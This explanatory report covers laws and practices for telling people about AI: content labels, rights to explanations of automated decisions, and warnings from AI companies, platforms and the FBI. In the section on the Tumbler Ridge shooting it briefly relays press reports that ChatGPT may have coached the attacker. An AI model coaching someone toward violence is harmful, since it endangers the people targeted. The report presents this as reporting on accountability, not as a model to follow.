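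Open-weight models weaken the reply further. The EU's duties cover complete AI systems released under open-source licences, but not a model that someone else must build into a system. For open-source releases, signatories of the code need only tell users in the documentation not to remove metadata marks. California's rule for download sites would go further, but it can't withdraw copies that people already have.

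Platforms could fill some of these gaps by searching for AI content themselves, as China requires. Content might then get a "suspected" label even if a scammer has stripped its metadata. But platforms would have to rely on detection software, which would wrongly label some of targets' genuine evidence. California avoids this by having platforms report only the provenance data they find, but this misses every file that has no such data.

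The laws may also help after the harm. To punish the operator of an undisclosed bot, a regulator has to prove that people talked to it without being told it was a bot. That can be easier than proving fraud, which requires evidence of intent and often of loss. But the regulator still has to find an operator within its reach, and the studio was in China.

### What labels do to readers

Even correct labels may not work as lawmakers intend, because people who see them on some items may infer that the rest are genuine. Researchers call this the *implied truth effect*. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues measured it in 2020 with warnings that a news story was false. In one experiment, more than 1,500 people read true and false headlines and decided which they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, another saw a "false" label on some false stories, and a third also saw "true" labels on some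 true ones.

| Labels shown | Would share false stories labelled "false" | Would share false stories without a label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "False" on some false stories | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "False" and "true" on some stories | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The warnings nearly halved sharing of the stories that carried them, but people were about a fifth more likely to share false stories without one. The effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Labelling true stories as well removed the effect, which supports having cameras attach provenance records to photos. If genuine photos often carried a record, viewers would have less reason to trust a photo without one.

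AI labels seem to have a similar side effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. The labels also made participants more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. Participants treated the label as evidence about the claim, though it described only the picture. A scammer who uses a stolen photo of a real surgeon could benefit from this, since an accurate labelling system would not flag the photo as AI-made.

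Labels also lower trust in honest people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether or not their audience already suspected it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people the same human-written Airbnb profiles, described as written either by AI or by the host. The AI description lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and host-written profiles. A dating app that labels some profiles as AI also shows people a mixture, so sincere users who had AI help with their English would have a reason to hide it.

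The size of a label's effect varies between studies. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a news article about a proposed policy on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. An AI label made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Yang in which an AI label had no significant effect, whether AI or a human wrote the content.

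Knowing that AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, labelled as the work of an AI or a human expert, or left unlabelled. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the size of the shift, although nearly everyone believed them. The participants had no romantic attachment to the sender, so the study can't show how a label would affect a romance-fraud target. The results do suggest that a notice such as "AI generated" needs to come with a warning about the danger. In experiments that *Unspectacular Feed* reviews, labels that warned of possible deception, alone or combined with the AI label, discouraged people from sharing misleading posts more than the AI label alone did.

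A label's wording and placement matter too. According to PPC Land, when the EU tested its icons on users in several countries, they found icons with a clear word such as "modified" easier to notice and understand than icons alone.

### Enforcement so far

In the best-known American case, thousands of voters received calls in a clone of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. A magician told NBC News that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for using a cloned voice, and a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, which shows that a regulator can act against the carrier even when the caller resists.

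China introduced labelling rules before the EU did. In February 2026, China's internet regulator announced that it had acted against thousands of accounts over unlabelled AI content. Such campaigns remove posts and accounts, but the people depicted in a fake may still not learn who made it.

The EU's duties took effect four months ago, and the deadline for marking the output of older systems passed three days ago. California rewrote its law two months after it took effect. National authorities in the EU can open cases on their own initiative or in response to complaints. A target who has encountered an undisclosed chatbot can file a complaint without having lost any money.

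## The right to be told about automated profiling and decisions

AI labels on pictures and chatbots don't help someone whose loan application fails, because she sees only the refusal. But she knows who made the decision, unlike someone whom a stalker or a security service profiles in secret. Several laws require lenders, employers, landlords or benefits offices to tell people about automated decisions. Most of these laws cover any program that scores or ranks people, so she doesn't have to show that the program counts as AI.

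Some of the laws require organisations to notify people even if nobody asks, while others entitle people to information only on request. The timing of notices also differs. A notice in the small print of an application form comes before the applicant has any reason to care about it, but one sent with a refusal reaches her when she can use it.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights against the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises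 it or the person explicitly consents. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to tell people about these decisions, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Controllers usually do this in a privacy notice. Article 15 lets people request the same information and a copy of their data.

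The duty to explain the logic behind a decision is certain only for solely automated decisions, so a lender can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that the agency's score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The applicant can then ask the agency to explain the score, even if an employee of the lender signed the refusal.

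### What counts as an explanation

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor credit risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the rating. The company said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it showed her suggested very good credit.

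In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision but refused, although the company had disclosed nothing more. CK went to a second court, whose expert wanted the company to hand over the formula, the exact values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. With these, she could have checked whether the explanation was true.

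The Court of Justice did not go that far. It ruled that a controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. For a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. CK could also demand the profile the operator had received and an explanation of why it differed from the one she had seen.

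If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. EU law therefore overrides an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret.

For most applicants, a statement such as "with €300 more income a month we would have accepted you" is more useful than an equation. But it can be true and misleading, because the applicant's postcode may also have counted against her. The ruling partly prevents this by requiring the controller to make clear which of her data it used. However, CK can't verify the calculation herself, and she was still trying to enforce the 2019 decision more than five years later.

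### The AI Act's notice and explanation

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to inform people when using certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them, so the notice also covers decisions in which a human makes the final choice. The listed high-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. The list doesn't mention tenant screening, though a credit score that a landlord relies on may qualify. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

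The Act's *Article 86*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also gives people a right to an explanation. If a deployer bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, it must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request, to anyone affected who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right is meant for cases that other EU law doesn't already cover, such as when an employee consults a score and then refuses a loan.

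It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the July amendments postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and left other dates unchanged. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant loses nothing by citing the article now, as long as she doesn't rely on it alone.

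### One access request, step by step

Suppose a woman in Vienna applies online for a €4,000 loan and receives a refusal two minutes later. The speed suggests that a program decided, but doesn't prove it. The lender's privacy notice gives a contact address for data protection. She writes to it, quoting her application number and Article 15 of the GDPR, and asks for:

- a copy of her data, including any score or profile, and the source of anything she did not supply herself
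- whether a program alone made the decision and, if an employee reviewed it, what that person could see and change
- which data counted, how the lender or its credit agency used them, and what difference in them would have led to acceptance
- the name of any company that supplied a score.

In the same letter, she asks for a human to review the refusal and, under Article 86, for an explanation of the AI's role. She sends a second request to the credit agency, since the lender may not know how the agency calculates its scores. The requests are free, and she doesn't have to give a reason.

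The lender must answer without undue delay and within one month. If the letter arrives on 7 December 2026, the answer is due by 7 January 2027. If the request is complex, the lender can take two more months, until 7 March, but it must tell her about the extension and explain why by 7 January.

A good answer might give her score and the pass mark, list her income, a recent move and an unpaid phone bill as the main factors, and state that she would have passed without the bill. If she checks the bill and finds that it belongs to someone else with the same name, she can demand a correction and a new decision.

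The lender may instead refuse some or all of the request. The usual grounds have answers.

| Lender's reason | What she can reply |
|---|---|
| An employee made the decision | She is still entitled to a copy of her data, including the score. If the lender drew strongly on the score, the credit agency has to explain it |
| The method is a trade secret | She is asking for an explanation, not the formula. The lender must give anything it considers protected to the authority or a court |
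| The answer would reveal other people's data | The authority or court decides this too |
| The request is unfounded or excessive | The lender has to prove it, which is hard for a single request after a refusal |
| It cannot confirm her identity | She can supply the application number and answer reasonable questions |

If the lender's answer is late or evasive, or contradicts the refusal, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority for free. Her complaint should include the refusal, her request and proof of the date she sent the request. The authority can order the lender to give it access to the data, so it can check things she can't. She can also go to court and claim compensation if the breach caused her damage.

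### US credit notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, the *adverse-action notice* must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The lender can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

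If the refusal relied on a consumer report, such as a credit history, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute errors. The act also covers landlords and employers who use such reports, and an employer must send the applicant a copy before rejecting her.

These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender can't avoid them by adding a human reviewer. But the notice doesn't have to mention an algorithm. A reason such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" could come from a loan officer or a machine-learning model. An applicant who reads it can correct a wrong income figure but doesn't learn enough to ask how the model works.

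### Colorado and California from January 2027

New rules in two states will require more. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 on jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits, with special arrangements for some sectors. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A deployer must give notice before using such technology, and a prominent public posting is enough.

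Within 30 days of a refusal, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also explain how the person can request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data used. The person can correct factual errors, but not scores or predictions, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it says it has done so. Unlike EU law, the act doesn't require it to show them to a court first. The act doesn't cover decisions by fraud-prevention tools, so an applicant whom a fraud filter wrongly rejects may be told nothing.

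California's regulations take effect on the same day but cover less. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The rules exclude insurance and public benefits. Where they do apply, the notice before use must contain more than Colorado's, including the kinds of data that affect the output and the role of any human. People can later ask for the output and how the business used it. Businesses must generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

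The difference between the two definitions matters in tenant screening. EPIC's *Tracking of Real Algorithmic Harms in California as Enforcement Continues* (2025), a list compiled by an American privacy group, cites a survey in which 37% of California landlords reported following the automated recommendation with no review. California's rules would cover those landlords if they were large enough, but might not cover a landlord who reads the report and agrees with it. Under Colorado's test, that landlord would probably still owe the tenant an explanation, because the recommendation affected the outcome.

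Colorado has not yet settled how its test works. According to Byte Back (2026), its attorney general proposed two versions of the rule on material influence in August, which differ mainly in how hard they would make it for a deployer to show that a human judged independently. A revised draft followed in October, and the final rules are due by 1 January. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must usually give a violator 60 days to fix the violation if it can be fixed. Lawmakers budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first fiscal year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

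The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants at least another year to comply. In its letter to the attorney general, Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), it objects that the office's promise to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. The promise is also bad for applicants, because a missing notice will seldom look egregious. A lawsuit by xAI, an AI company, could also delay the law's start, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May.

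| Law | Unasked | On request | Does a human decision-maker end the duty? | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Privacy notice | Data, logic and consequences, within a month | Often, unless the human drew strongly on a score | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Use of a high-risk system | – | No | From December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | – | The system's role and main elements of the decision | No | Apparently since August 2026 |
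| US credit law | Reasons for refusal, or the right to ask for them | Reasons and credit report | No, but the notice need not mention an algorithm | Now |
| Colorado | Posted notice, then an explanation within 30 days of refusal | System, developer and data used | Only if the output did not materially influence the decision | From January 2027 |
| California | Detailed notice before use | Output, logic and use | Yes, if the reviewer is competent and has authority | From January 2027 |

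### Whether organisations comply

New York City's notice law is the most closely studied. Since July 2023, employers there have had to notify candidates at least ten business days before using an automated hiring tool and publish an independent bias audit of the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

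The other 378 employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Someone who finds no notice therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no algorithm, uses one the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law. California's test for human involvement creates a similar uncertainty.

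The city agency that enforces the law received only two complaints in two years, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

In a study published in 2022, Jacob Dexe and colleagues had customers send access requests to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, asking how they set premiums. Many answers had shortcomings or omissions. The researchers suggested that wording differences between the GDPR's language versions could lead companies to interpret the duty differently. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice treated the various meanings of "meaningful" as complementary, so an insurer can no longer choose the narrowest. The requests predate the ruling, so they don't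 show how insurers would answer now.

Kayser-Bril reports in *Fighting in the Dark* that French welfare claimants can ask for details of the algorithms that assess them, but several said they wouldn't because it might bring extra scrutiny. The people who oversee the payments also handle the requests. Soizic Pénicaud, a digital rights researcher, and several civil society groups filed freedom of information requests instead, and in November 2023 the welfare agency released the algorithm. Analysis showed that it treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people as potential fraud risks. A group can ask on everyone's behalf without exposing an individual claimant, though the answer won't explain why a particular person was refused.

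In the United States, rules on the government's own use of AI may give a claimant no enforceable rights. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 AI governance documents from 19 states, concentrating on North Carolina, and interviews with nine members of that state's AI council. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but adds that it creates no enforceable right. The researchers found nothing in force that gave a benefits claimant an AI-specific right to learn of the AI's role, challenge its use or have its errors corrected. A state plan recommends, but does not require, disclosure in benefits decisions by March 2027.

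Claimants there can still inspect their case file and appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court. A 2024 memorandum required federal agencies to notify people about some uses of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept those for human oversight and appeals.

### Inferring the algorithm from refusals

Some applicants who were not told about automated screening have inferred it from their rejections. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a human resources company, and got none of them. He knew they used Workday because their job adverts led to application pages on its platform. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated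 by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

A long run of refusals is weaker evidence of discrimination than it feels. If an applicant has a 3% chance of success each time, the chance of 100 refusals in a row is about 5%, so it will happen to many people in a large job market without any discrimination. At a 10% chance each time, it would happen to about one person in 38,000. Both figures assume that the decisions are independent, and Mobley suspected they were not, because the employers all used the same software. A rejection sent at night is better evidence of automation, since few recruiters read applications then, but it doesn't show that the program discriminated.

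In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over across the country to join the age claim. A lawsuit that gets this far can force a company to disclose records that no applicant could have requested, so a plausible inference can lead to proof. Few rejected applicants have the time or the lawyers to bring such a lawsuit.

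Other applicants want the notice itself. In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, arguing that its assessments of candidates are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the courts agree, employers who use these assessments would have to tell applicants about the report and give them a copy before rejecting them.

Applicants can preserve the evidence for such an inference for free by saving the job advert, the exact times of the application and the refusal, and the web address of each application page, since the address may include the software supplier's name. Adverts and application pages often disappear once a vacancy closes.

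## Warnings from AI companies, platforms and police

Derek Mobley had to infer from his job rejections that a program had screened him, but in fraud and stalking cases a company or agency often knows about the harm before the target does. An AI company may have read a stalker's questions to its chatbot, the FBI may be tracing payments to a scammer, or a phone maker may have noticed an attempt to break into a device. The target usually finds out only if the company or agency decides to tell them.

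### From a flagged chat to the police

OpenAI has described its procedure most fully, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context and look for a pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

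The threshold for a ban is lower, since breaking the usage rules is enough. OpenAI can therefore close an account for violent content without telling anyone but the account's owner. It may alert a teenager's parents to signs of acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Both measures are meant to help the user, and the policy does not mention contacting anyone the user has threatened.

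Google's general policy on government requests lets it give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 misuse report that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", a phrase that sets no threshold. A company may also take no action after its systems flag an account. According to a lawsuit against Google, its systems flagged the account of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025, 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

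The police can also approach the company first. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses the content of chats to American police only with a warrant or its equivalent, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, when officers must explain why they don't have time to get a warrant. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. These figures cover only requests from governments, not cases where OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative.

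OpenAI normally notifies users before handing over their data, unless the law forbids it. OpenAI can also withhold the notice if sending it could endanger someone. Its policy has no similar provision for notifying the target.

### Who hears about it after a ban

AI companies' reports on misuse usually end by describing a ban and listing whom the company informed. The table covers five operations that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2025 and 2026.

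| Operation | Who was harmed or targeted | Whom the company reported telling |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion (Anthropic, August 2025) | At least 17 organisations, and the people in their records | "Key partners" |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage (Anthropic, November 2025) | About 30 organisations | Authorities, and affected organisations "as appropriate" |
| Dating scam in Indonesia (OpenAI, February 2026) | Probably hundreds of men a month | No victims, in Reuters' summary |
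| Russian espionage (Anthropic, September 2026) | More than 20 organisations, hotel guests and individual officials | Authorities and industry partners, "where appropriate" |
| Chinese dating apps (Anthropic, September 2026) | At least 25,000 users | Apple, Google and other AI companies |

Only the November 2025 report, on an espionage campaign that ran largely on Claude, clearly mentions notifying victims, and those victims were organisations. A company is easier to warn than a private person because it has a published address and often a security team. In the extortion case, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes sharing technical indicators, which help others recognise the same attacker. The organisations would have learned of the theft anyway, since the criminal left ransom notes on their machines. The people whose medical and financial records were stolen got no ransom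 note and depended on those organisations to tell them.

The Russian operators in the September report reached some targets through at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. They diverted the traffic of guests who connected, along with an identifier for each guest's device. Anthropic could have given the authorities the names of the Wi-Fi companies, but it would have needed the hotels' records to find most of the guests.

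In OpenAI's Indonesian case, a fake dating service pressed men to complete tasks requiring large payments. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises the case but does not mention OpenAI contacting them. The operators used ChatGPT to write advertisements and promotional text, and those drafts would not contain customers' phone numbers. Providers therefore often have a good practical reason for not warning individuals. That reason does not apply when a scammer pastes in a target's messages or a stalker types an address.

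### Operation Level Up

The best-documented programme for warning individuals is the FBI's Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024 with support from the US Secret Service. It looks for people who are still paying into a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. Agents use social media and public information about transactions, according to TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*, and complaints to IC3, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *American crypto fraud topped $11 billion*.

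The method relies on the public ledger, or blockchain, in which most cryptocurrencies record every payment. The ledger lists amounts and account codes but no names. When a victim reports the code she sent money to, investigators can look up the other accounts that paid into it. To identify the owner of one of those accounts, they presumably need information from the exchange where the owner bought the currency. They don't have to know whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

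FBI agents email victims first and then telephone, according to the Baltimore television station WMAR. One agent, who had contacted about 60 victims, had called people at work. The table gives the FBI's totals at four dates. The periods overlap, and the last column is the saving divided by the number of people notified.

| Period | People notified | Unaware of the fraud | Estimated saving | Saving per person |
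|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to February 2025 | Over 5,000 | 76% | $318 million | About $64,000 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | 6,475 | 77% | $401 million | About $62,000 |
| Calendar year 2025 | 3,780 | 78% | $225.8 million | About $60,000 |
| January 2024 to April 2026 | Almost 9,000 | – | $562 million | About $62,000 |

The second row comes from the law firm Orrick (2025), and the last from the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. At the end of 2025, the totals were over 8,000 people and over $500 million. More than three in four did not know anything was wrong, so few of them would have gone to the police that week.

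WMAR describes the saving as an estimate of money that people had planned to send and then did not. Nobody can check what would have happened without the call. The figure is too high if some victims would have grown suspicious or run out of money first, and too low if the swindlers would have come back for more. Large cases also raise the average. Agents stopped one man from cashing in $750,000 of retirement savings and a woman from selling her home for a $500,000 "investment". Those two cases add up to about 20 times the average saving, so the typical saving is probably well below $60,000.

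Still, even if the FBI's figure is double the true amount, the programme must have saved a good deal of money. In 2025 agents also referred 38 of the people they notified to a specialist for suicide intervention, according to KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*.

Scams also commonly begin with an unexpected call from someone claiming to be from the FBI. Anyone who gets one can look up the local field office's number and call it, the same check that works for a call from a supposed relative. A real agent will not ask for money or an account password.

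### Alerts about state-sponsored attacks

Apple and Google warn individual users about attacks they could hardly detect themselves. Since 2021 Apple has sent "threat notifications" to people it believes were individually targeted with mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments. By 2024 it had notified people in more than 150 countries. The user gets an email and a message, and a banner appears when she signs in to her Apple account on the web. She can check that an alert is genuine by typing in that page's address herself, signing in and looking for the banner. Apple never asks users in these alerts to follow a link, install an app or give a password.

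Google has warned account holders about government-backed attackers since 2012. A warning means Google has detected an attempt, such as a phishing email, which may have failed. WhatsApp has also warned targets of particular campaigns. In January 2025 it told about 90 people, including journalists, that customers of the spyware maker Paragon had targeted them.

Apple and Google design their warnings to avoid tipping off attackers. Apple doesn't explain what triggered a notification, because the details could help attackers avoid detection next time. Google sends its warnings in batches, some time after the event, so that attackers can't work out which of their moves it noticed. As a result, warnings arrive late and include little detail. A target may learn that a state is interested in her but not which one, and she can't tell from the alert whether AI was involved.

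Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dating services have an advantage over AI providers because the target is their own customer. A Vermont law requires a dating service that bans someone for suspected fraud to warn members in the state who had replied to that person, normally within 24 hours. This helps against a swindler on an honest app, but not against a fraudulent studio that runs the app itself.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

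On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two of the victims were members of her family, and six died at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) put the number of injured at about 25. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and considered alerting the police at the time, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026).

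O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister about how the company had handled the account. An automated system detected it, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to have discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

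She got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. OpenAI found this account after the police released her name. It told the police about her chats only after the shooting.

Nobody can know whether a referral eight months earlier would have saved anyone. As of April, neither OpenAI nor the authorities had released the content of the chats. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, described press reports in September suggesting that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. Seven families of people killed or injured are suing OpenAI, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). If she never named her victims in the chats, a duty to tell the police might have produced a warning, but a duty to warn targets would not have.

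### The Tarasoff duty

American lawyers usually start from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The clinicians notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026), a law professor at Drexel University, argues for extending *Tarasoff* to AI companies.

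In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim once they determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger. By Lior's count, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 allow them to disclose a threat, and four recognise no such duty. In California a therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. OpenAI's policy provides only for notifying the police, which is roughly what the clinicians in the California case did in 1969.

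Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn for AI companies, which would apply only after an automated system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. The argument is that the company then has special knowledge of a danger and can easily act on it. AI companies also work under weaker confidentiality rules than therapists, who must break a strict duty of confidentiality to give a warning.

The weakness of the analogy is that the court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, in which a trained person examines someone over weeks. A reviewer at an AI company reads a transcript by someone they have never met, who may be writing a novel. But the transcript may contain a plan that the user would never tell a therapist.

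### Objections and replies

Critics' first objection concerns users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and violent thoughts, and Osman (2026) reports warnings from Canadian advocates that efforts to prevent another shooting could expose such conversations. Luke Neilson, whose organisation campaigns against Canada's proposed law, argues in an Epoch Times opinion article that police could obtain private messages without the court permission they would otherwise need. However, OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read the flagged ones, so a duty limited to those cases would add disclosure but no new reading. This argument is weaker if the duty leads companies to scan more. A warning to a target can also be short, telling her that she may be in danger and whom to call without sharing the chat.

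False alarms are harder to answer, because violent talk is much more common than violence. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users will attack someone, and an automated system catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, or about 100,000 people. If reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 72 of the 90 true ones, about 1,000 harmless users and 72 dangerous ones remain, so only about one warning in 15 is right. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, most warnings would still be wrong.

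A wrong warning can make the accused person lose a job or bring armed police to the door, and it can frighten someone for months. Companies, platforms and police should therefore warn in fewer cases. Few of the people who write about killing say they will kill a former partner, give her address and ask when she leaves work, and those who do are more likely to be dangerous. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, likewise suggests starting with the most serious and credible threats.

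A company may not know whom to warn if a user identifies the target only as, say, "Emma from the gym". That could be any of thousands of women, and writing to the wrong one would frighten her and reveal something about the user. The company could have an AI agent search for the target, but the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested sometimes named the wrong person. A missing name need not end the duty, because the court's opinion in Tarasoff describes an unnamed girl who was readily identifiable. Lior describes her as identified by name. The police are better placed than the company to find the target. They can use the name and payment details on the user's account, then ask the user's family or look up earlier complaints. In the Florida case, officers who had OpenAI's records went to check that the woman was safe.

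A warning may also alert the offender and make him more dangerous, if the target confronts him or he notices that she has moved. But banning his account alerts him too, and the company can then no longer see what he is planning. If leaving the account open doesn't help him in the meantime, the company can report the case to the police, let them reach the target with an advocate's help, and only then close the account. It can also delay the notice that it normally sends to users whose data the police have requested.

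A duty to warn cannot cover a model that runs on the offender's own computer, because no company sees the conversations. Someone planning a stabbing can download an open-weight model, and a well-publicised duty may lead more people to do so. But this isn't much of a reason to ignore what providers do see, since Zhou and Van Rootselaar both used ChatGPT under accounts that OpenAI could read. The more serious worry, which Lior raises, is that a company might stop monitoring to avoid knowledge that creates a duty, though she expects courts to reject wilful blindness.

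Companies can report harm on a large scale. US law requires online services to report the child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, and OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. This works because the law defines the material and names one recipient, and because matching software can recognise known images. These conditions do not yet exist for threats in private chats.

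### What the law requires now

No law in the United States, Canada or the EU appears to require an AI provider to tell a target that a user is threatening, stalking or defrauding them. Providers' existing duties are owed to the authorities or to the user.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to inform the police when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The law is unsettled on how far chatbots count as hosting services. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what online services may reveal about their users' messages, and its emergency exception allows disclosure only to government agencies. If the act covers chatbots, a company that sent a target excerpts from a stalker's chats could be breaking it. A warning that left out the chats' content would carry less legal risk.

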